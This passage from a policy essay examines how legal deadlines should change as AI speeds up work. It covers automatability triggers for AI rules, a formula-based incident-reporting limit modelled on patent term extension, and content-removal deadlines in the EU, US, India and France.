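Dependency is how much else relies on the rule. If changes arrive twice as often, the company reviews twice as often. Sarker hasn't tested the formula in a real organisation, and somebody still has to choose the constant and score the other factors.

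An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the limit disappears if they do nothing. That would be risky for a deadline that protects the public from slow incident reports, since a busy legislature could let it lapse by accident. It would be safer to have the limit shorten automatically if a review is missed.

### Wait until AI can do the compliance work

In a paper the Institute for Law and AI published in January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier propose that a law could include an *automatability trigger*, which would bring some duties into force only once software can do most of the work at an acceptable price. They expect AI to take over much of what AI laws require, such as testing models, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. The two usually disagree about how much regulation there should be.

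Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Human experts do most of the testing for this at present, which a small company may not be able to afford. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that:

- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models
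- misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms
- produces a summary that a person can check.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show how hard such a trigger is to write. If companies test 1,000 models and ten are dangerous, the test will catch nearly all ten and also flag about ten harmless ones, so about half of its alarms will be false. The $10,000 limit doesn't cover the cost of sorting the real alarms from the false ones.

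O'Keefe and Frazier admit that regulators would find it hard to measure how much money a tool really saves. They also warn that criminals could use the test to train a more dangerous model. Their most important objection is that the law may start too late, because models could become dangerous before anyone automates the test for danger.

The obvious remedy is to add a latest date, which the sample clause lacks. The ban would then start in, say, two years even if nobody had built the test. Small companies might face the high costs the trigger was supposed to spare them, but they would have had two years' warning. The trigger would still encourage developers to build the test, since they would know it would have customers.

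The method suits precise duties best. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsnarling the Red Tape* that software can apply requirements that are well specified and measurable. One company, Symbium, has encoded parts of California's permit rules to automate approvals for home solar panels. Judging whether a model's deception has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe is much harder to automate.

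AI also can't shorten a wait that the law requires. O’Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month period in which a company may not distribute its newest model's weights.

### Choose what happens when time runs out

Drafters can make approval automatic when the time limit expires, as in American drug trials, or make the company wait for a decision, as with new chemicals. Either default can tempt someone to cause delay. A company that expects automatic approval on day 30 might send 5,000 pages on day 28. The usual solution is to pause the time limit until the agency has everything it needs, but officials can abuse that by asking an unnecessary question on day 29. Allowing only one pause, with a maximum length, would limit both abuses.

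Lawmakers should also consider whether they could undo a mistaken approval. The FDA can stop a drug trial that has begun, though this may be too late for some patients. Nobody can recall an AI model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so waiting is the safer default for releasing weights. Automatic approval would be easier to defend for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off.

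An adjustable limit needs a default of its own, in case the official who is supposed to update it doesn't.

### A reporting clause worked through

American patent law already contains a formula with a measurement, a fraction and a cap. A drug company uses up part of its patent while testing the drug, and a 1984 law gives some of that time back. FDA's *Small Business Assistance* explains the calculation, which counts only time after the patent was issued:

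extension = half the testing time + the approval time, up to 5 years

The patent extension equals half the time spent on testing plus all the time spent on approval, up to a maximum of five years. Six years of testing and one of approval give a four-year extension. Nine years of testing and one of approval would give five and a half, so the company gets the five-year maximum. The patent also can't run for more than 14 years after approval.

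A clause on reporting AI incidents could work in a similar way:

- A developer must report a serious incident within the current limit, counted from the day it has enough information to reasonably believe that one happened.
- The limit is half the measured process time, but at least 3 days and at most 15.
- Every six months an agency measures the process time and publishes the new limit, which takes effect 30 days later.
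- If the agency is late, the limit is 3 days until it publishes.

The clause also has to specify which process to measure. The company's own investigation is a bad choice. If companies took 20 days, the limit would be 10. Once they had sped up to meet it, the next measurement would cut the limit to 5 days, and the one after that to the minimum of 3. This would happen within about a year, even if incidents had become no more dangerous.

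It would be better to measure how long somebody else would need to cause the same harm. Testers could time how long a competent person using publicly available models needs to repeat recent incidents in a safe test environment. The IAEA similarly bases its goals on how fast a state could make bomb parts.

| Measured process time | Reporting limit | Time left before someone could repeat the harm |
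|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 15 days | 25 days |
| 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 8 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 2 days | 3 days | None, and the report is a day late |

The last column assumes that the other person starts when the company learns of the incident. Setting the deadline at half the process time leaves officials the other half to warn people, and provides a margin if AI improves between measurements. If, before the next measurement, AI shortens a 20-day process to 10 days, a report on day 10 arrives just as someone could repeat the harm. If the process gets any shorter, the report arrives too late, and the agency needs to measure more often.

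The clause is meant to fail for a two-day process, because half of two days is one day, and a company may not understand an incident that quickly. For the most dangerous cases, lawmakers would need to require a separate emergency warning, like the 24-hour rule that the three American states already have.

### Could companies game it?

If the clause had measured companies' own investigations, they could have earned a longer limit by working slowly. Patent law reduces this temptation because a drug company that wastes a month of testing gets back only half a month of patent term. The FDA also deducts any time when it finds the company wasn't diligent, and anyone may ask it to investigate. Nobody had done so when the agency wrote its explanation. Drug companies may have been diligent, but Troutman's *Due Diligence* notes that there has been little guidance on what diligence means or how to challenge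 an extension.

Timing outside testers avoids most of this problem. A developer could still try to make its model look harder to misuse during the test, so the agency should use several companies' models, including ones that anyone can download. If testers take 20 days with the slowest model and 6 days with the fastest, the agency should use the 6-day figure, because a criminal can choose the fastest model.

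A company could also put off believing that an incident had happened. The formula doesn't prevent this, but the reasonable-belief test helps if officials can see when the first warning appeared in the company's records.

### Who settles an argument about the number?

The FDA publishes the dates it used to calculate each extension. In one notice, it confirmed that it had approved a drug application on May 3, 2022, and invited anyone who knew of a mistake in the dates to ask for a correction. People have 180 days to challenge a company's diligence, after which the calculation becomes final.

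Approval dates are easy to check. The time testers need is more debatable, because it depends on their skill, their tools and the incidents they choose. But many disagreements about it don't affect the limit, because the limit has a minimum and a maximum. Any process time up to 6 days gives a limit of 3 days, and any process time of 30 days or more gives 15. Between 6 and 30 days, an error of four days changes the limit by only two.

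A challenge period of 180 days would be too long here, because the agency would have its next measurement ready by then. The agency could instead accept objections during the 30 days before a limit takes effect and correct clear mistakes. Later objections could influence the next measurement, but the current limit would stay in force.

### Would a company know its deadline?

The limit should be the one in force on the day the company first has enough information. For example, if that day is June 28 and the limit is then 10 days, the report is due on July 8, even if a new limit of 5 days takes effect on July 1. Otherwise the deadline could move while engineers were investigating.

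Even with this protection, a company operating in several states might have to follow several changing limits. To be safe, its lawyers would probably tell staff to report everything within three days. In that case, lawmakers could have set a fixed three-day limit and saved the cost of the tests.

This is a serious argument against the clause for incident reports. New York and Illinois already require a report within 72 hours, and a short first report takes little work if the company can add details later. The formula makes more sense where hurrying can do harm. For instance, a patch that a company installs without testing can shut down a hospital's computers, so it may be worth allowing ten days when attackers need twenty.

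### Does the agency have the power to change it?

In the United States, Congress can leave decisions to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The clause provides much more guidance than that, because lawmakers choose the fraction, the minimum and the maximum, and the agency only measures. State constitutions have their own limits on delegation, but a deadline that can move only between 3 and 15 days should be easier to defend than a power to set any deadline.

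The EU would have to amend the AI Act before the Commission could change the incident-reporting deadlines by delegated act. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists the provisions that the Commission can change this way, and the article on incident reporting isn't among them. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether a reporting deadline is an "essential" part of the law, because they can't delegate the power to change essential parts.

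The agency might want to hire a private evaluator to run the tests, but it should check and adopt the result itself, because a company that earns money from AI developers shouldn't set their legal deadlines. The agency would also have some hidden discretion, because its choice of testers affects the limit. If experts need 6 days to repeat an incident and beginners need 30, the limit would be 3 days with experts and 15 with beginners. The legislature should choose the type of tester when it writes the clause.

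## When should a time limit stay long?

The reporting limit in the worked example could never fall below three days, because a company needs some time to find out what happened. The case for keeping other limits long rests on five claims:

- Some delays are themselves the protection.
- Some facts take time to appear, however fast anyone analyses them.
- Very short deadlines lead to poor work.
- If people can't work as fast as a limit demands, software ends up making the decision.
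- Rules written for an imagined future lock in mistakes.

### Delays that are the protection

In the EU, someone who buys a coat online usually has 14 days to change their mind. Software can compare a thousand coats in a second, but that is no reason to cut the period to an hour, because the buyer has a right to the time itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets national authorities order a company to remove terrorist content from its website within one hour. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure and the deadlines at least 12 hours before it sends a company its first order. A company that uses AI to summarise the explanation still needs those hours to decide who will be on duty.

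India's government gave less warning in February 2026, when it cut the time for obeying removal orders from 36 hours to three. The draft that the technology ministry published in October did not include the new limit, according to TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours*, so nobody could comment on it. Platforms then had 10 days to prepare, Mondaq reports.

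Scheuerman (2004) argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* that liberal constitutions are designed for legislators to debate slowly, courts to consider past events, and the executive to act at once. When society speeds up, power shifts towards the executive because it can keep up most easily. Cutting a legislature's debating time so that it can keep up too would remove the reason for having a legislature.

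The theory is plausible but hard to test, since executives also gain power through wars and economic crises. In the *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a research plan on the subject, van Kersbergen criticizes theories of social acceleration for lacking "causal and empirical precision".

Extra time can improve a law. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act didn't define general-purpose AI. Lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add rules for such models. If they had finished in a year, the Act would have needed an amendment almost immediately. Enow, a public policy student, argues in the essay *The 30-Day problem* that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that a hurried government overlooks.

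But time protects only people who know they have it.

### Facts that take time to appear

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Researchers discovered that some of the daughters had developed a rare cancer, typically in their late teens or early twenties. Faster analysis of the mothers' data could not have shown this in 1950, because the oldest of these daughters were still children.

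Studying more people can't replace studying them for longer when harm is slow to appear. Following 10,000 patients for one year and following 1,000 patients for ten years both produce 10,000 patient-years, but only the longer study can detect harm that begins in year five. AI might find an early warning sign, such as a change in the blood, but researchers would still have to wait at least once to see whether the harm follows before they knew the sign was reliable.

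This claim is the strongest of the five, but it justifies fewer long limits than one might think. A 20-year wait before approving DES would have protected the daughters. The same wait for every drug would leave millions of sick people untreated, so regulators approve drugs earlier and require companies to keep watching for harm. Reacting faster would also have helped with DES. A 1953 trial found that the drug didn't prevent miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years.

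Some reviews take a long time because finding problems takes effort, which AI can speed up. For example, an AI model found a weakness in the digital signature method HAWK that had been there from the start. Other reviews have to wait for harm to appear, and AI cannot shorten the wait for a cancer that takes 20 years to develop.

### Do very short deadlines produce poor work?

Laws on removing online content are a good source of evidence because their time limits range from one hour to two days. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the consent of the person shown. India's limits are listed in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the technology ministry's answers to common questions.

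| Law | Time limit | It starts with | Who has judged the content by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, intimate images | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | Only the person asking |
| India, official orders | 3 hours (previously 36) | An order from a court or the government | The court or the government |
| India, intimate or altered images | 2 hours (previously 24) | A complaint | Only the person complaining |
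| EU, terrorist content | 1 hour | An order from a national authority | The authority, with written reasons |

The EU has the shortest limit, one hour, but leaves the platform the least to decide. An official has already judged the content, so the platform only has to carry out the order, and it can object afterwards. An American platform has 48 hours, but it has to work out whether the person complaining is the person in the picture and whether they agreed to its publication.

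A 2020 French law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove "clearly illegal" hate speech, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material that the authorities had reported (Library of Congress, 2020). The Constitutional Council struck these duties down in June 2020. It found that one hour was too short to assess whether a post was unlawful, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020). The EU adopted its own one-hour limit ten months later.

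The EU's rights agency, FRA, has since asked companies how they cope. In its report *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), one company says it always removes the content first and reviews it later. Some large platforms try to check first but usually run out of time, even when the content doesn't look like terrorism to them. An expert from one company thought legitimate posts would disappear only "in rare cases". FRA interviewed 62 experts and doesn't present them as representative.

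The number of orders is also small. According to Facebook figures that Albus cites in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, the company received 143 requests in 2023, found that only 15 were valid orders, and removed or restricted content in response to 10. That year it removed 6.1 million items under its own rules on dangerous organisations, violence and promoting crime. If Facebook often removes lawful posts about terrorism, nearly all of those mistakes must happen where the one-hour limit doesn't apply. Nobody seems to have compared error rates under one-hour, 24-hour and 48-hour limits, which would be the best test of the claim.

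Penalties may matter more than hours. Under the American law, a platform can pay up to $53,088 for each violation, according to Mondaq, whereas the Act shields it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. A platform that cares only about money will remove a picture without checking if:

chance that the request is justified × expected fine > cost of removing a lawful picture

Suppose the government catches and fines one violation in a hundred, so the expected fine is about $531, and removing a lawful picture costs the platform $10 in lost business. The platform will remove the picture even if 49 out of 50 requests are false. Giving it a week instead of 48 hours wouldn't change the result. A longer limit improves the work only if somebody has a reason to use the extra time, for example because users can appeal and the platform has to pay for mistakes.

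### Who decides when people can't keep up?

Covering every hour of the week takes more than four full-time employees, since there are 168 hours in a week and each person works about 40. A start-up with two employees can't reliably obey a 3 a.m. order within an hour. One expert told FRA that start-ups are very unlikely to meet a time limit under 24 hours.

Authorities sometimes make a short limit harder to meet by collecting posts and sending many orders at once. If 24 orders arrive together and each takes 20 minutes to check, one person can finish in a working day, but a one-hour limit would require eight people. A small company can remove every post without reading it or buy software to decide which to remove. FRA found that smaller companies were especially likely to defer to the authorities.

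The EU law makes some allowance for small companies. The one-hour limit doesn't start while a company is unable to comply for reasons beyond its control, and courts or regulators must consider the company's size when setting a penalty. Some officials told FRA that they accept removal within 24 hours. That leniency suggests many orders aren't urgent, but a start-up can't safely rely on it.

Software also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Besides setting a three-hour limit, India requires platforms to use automated tools to find and block content that legal orders have already restricted (webindia123, *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision*, 2026). *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that this duty has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms.

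LiveLaw (2026), a legal news service, is suing because two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings became unavailable in India. An official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing filed another case on November 25 over posts related to the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. The courts haven't yet decided whether these removals were wrong. Both cases challenge the automated blocking, which would be a problem even with a 36-hour limit.

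The video removals still show how officials and a platform can each deny responsibility. An official could say that nobody ordered the removal of those particular videos, and Meta could say that the rules required the software. A matching program may detect a banned clip but not detect that a journalist is reporting on it.

Challenging India's blocking rules in court takes far longer than obeying them. The government gives platforms three hours to comply. In July, the Bombay High Court gave the government about two more weeks, until July 29, to respond to the comedian Kunal Kamra's challenge to the rules (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*).

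Under the EU law, authorities can't force a company to use automated tools, and a company that chooses to use them must provide safeguards such as human checks. Albus argues that the law encourages automation anyway, and that companies can use trade secret protection to hide how their software works. Barring authorities from requiring automated tools does little good if no company can meet the time limit without them.

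### Rules for an imagined future

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should mostly resist writing special rules for new technology and should keep legal change "rare, modest, and general". Lawmakers have to guess where a technology is going, so they end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Large companies then shape the rules to suit themselves, and the rules become too cumbersome to update. Dickinson traces the habit of writing special rules back through panics over magazines, elevators and the printing press, and thinks that general laws on fraud, contracts and injury can handle most new problems.

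A forecast alone is a weak reason to shorten a time limit. The 2026 data on Linux fixes, for example, were consistent with both exponential growth and a curve that levels off. A legislature that planned for exponential growth could set a limit so short that only the largest companies could meet it. India's new three-hour limit also reaches well beyond new technology. It came in a package of rules on AI-generated content but applies to orders under any Indian law, DW reports.

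However, keeping a 30-day limit also relies on a forecast that 30 days will still be right next year. If rules are as hard to update as Dickinson believes, a limit that is too long will be as hard to change as one that is too short. General law also tends to work after the damage. A court can award compensation three years after a database is stolen, but a patch deadline is supposed to prevent the theft.

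So the argument supports waiting for measurements before changing a limit and using flexible wording such as "without undue delay". It doesn't show that existing limits deserve special trust.

### Who suffers from the delay?

Delay also harms people. Thousands of people may copy an intimate picture while a platform spends 48 hours considering a request to remove it. In 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, murdered 51 people and broadcast the shooting live on Facebook. The experts who spoke to FRA, including those worried about free speech, agreed that footage like this needs to come down fast, though some doubted that every pamphlet or song was equally urgent. CISA's three-day patch limit rests on the same concern, since attackers can act while defenders are still deciding what to do.

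AI can also help the slower party, which weakens the case for long limits. A two-person start-up could use it to compare an order with the post overnight and wake somebody only if they don't match. A user could use it to draft an appeal in minutes. But officials told FRA that human judgement is still indispensable, partly because Arabic phrases can change meaning between dialects and translation tools often miss this. AI is more useful for deciding which cases need human review than for replacing the reviewer.

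The most promising reply is to take quick, temporary action and deliberate afterwards. The EU law does this for cross-border orders. If German officials order an Irish-based platform to remove a post, the platform or the user has 48 hours to ask the Irish authority to review the order. The authority then has 72 hours to decide. If it finds that the order seriously violates the law or fundamental rights, the platform must restore the post immediately.

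A user who learns of the removal on Monday at noon and takes the full 48 hours could therefore have the post back by Saturday at noon. That is quick for a legal procedure but too late for a post announcing a demonstration on Thursday. The removal also stands if nobody asks for a review and the authority doesn't start one itself. A safer rule would restore the post after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer confirmed the order.

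Regulators could use temporary powers elsewhere too. A Verfassungsblog post discusses a proposal for a European AI office that could order interim measures in urgent cases. The office might, for example, suspend a chatbot feature for two weeks while a longer consultation on permanent rules continues. The post concedes that giving officials more power reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat. Lawmakers can limit that loss by keeping the right to take the power back, as EU lawmakers do when they let the Commission amend a law.

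Temporary powers also tend to last. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date works better if renewing the power requires new evidence and a decision by someone other than the official who uses it.

### A test for a long limit

Before shortening a limit, lawmakers could ask:

1. What do people do during this time, step by step?
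2. Which steps have become faster for the people the limit protects?
3. If the limit turns out to be too short, can anyone undo the harm, and how does that harm compare with the harm from waiting?

Suppose a city must wait 60 days before closing a bus route. Printing and posting the notices used to take 20 days, passengers needed 25 days to see them and hold a meeting, and clerks needed 15 days to type up and sort the objections. Email cuts the 20 days to one, and AI cuts the 15 days to two. The passengers still need their 25 days, so the limit could fall to 28 days. If the city cut it to three days, the time its own work now takes, passengers would lose the 25 days that protected them.

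If a city can easily restart a bus route it has cancelled, a slightly short consultation period does little harm. If it plans to sell the buses and build on the depot, it should allow more time than the consultation seems to need. If the buses have faulty brakes, it should take them off the road today and hold the 28-day consultation while they are out of service.

The city should answer the first question by checking when objections arrived in earlier cases, rather than relying on anyone's memory of why the limit exists. If no passenger in ten years has objected after day 15 of the 25, the passengers' share may be too long as well. Many objections on the final day would be harder to interpret, because people leave things to the last day whatever the limit is.
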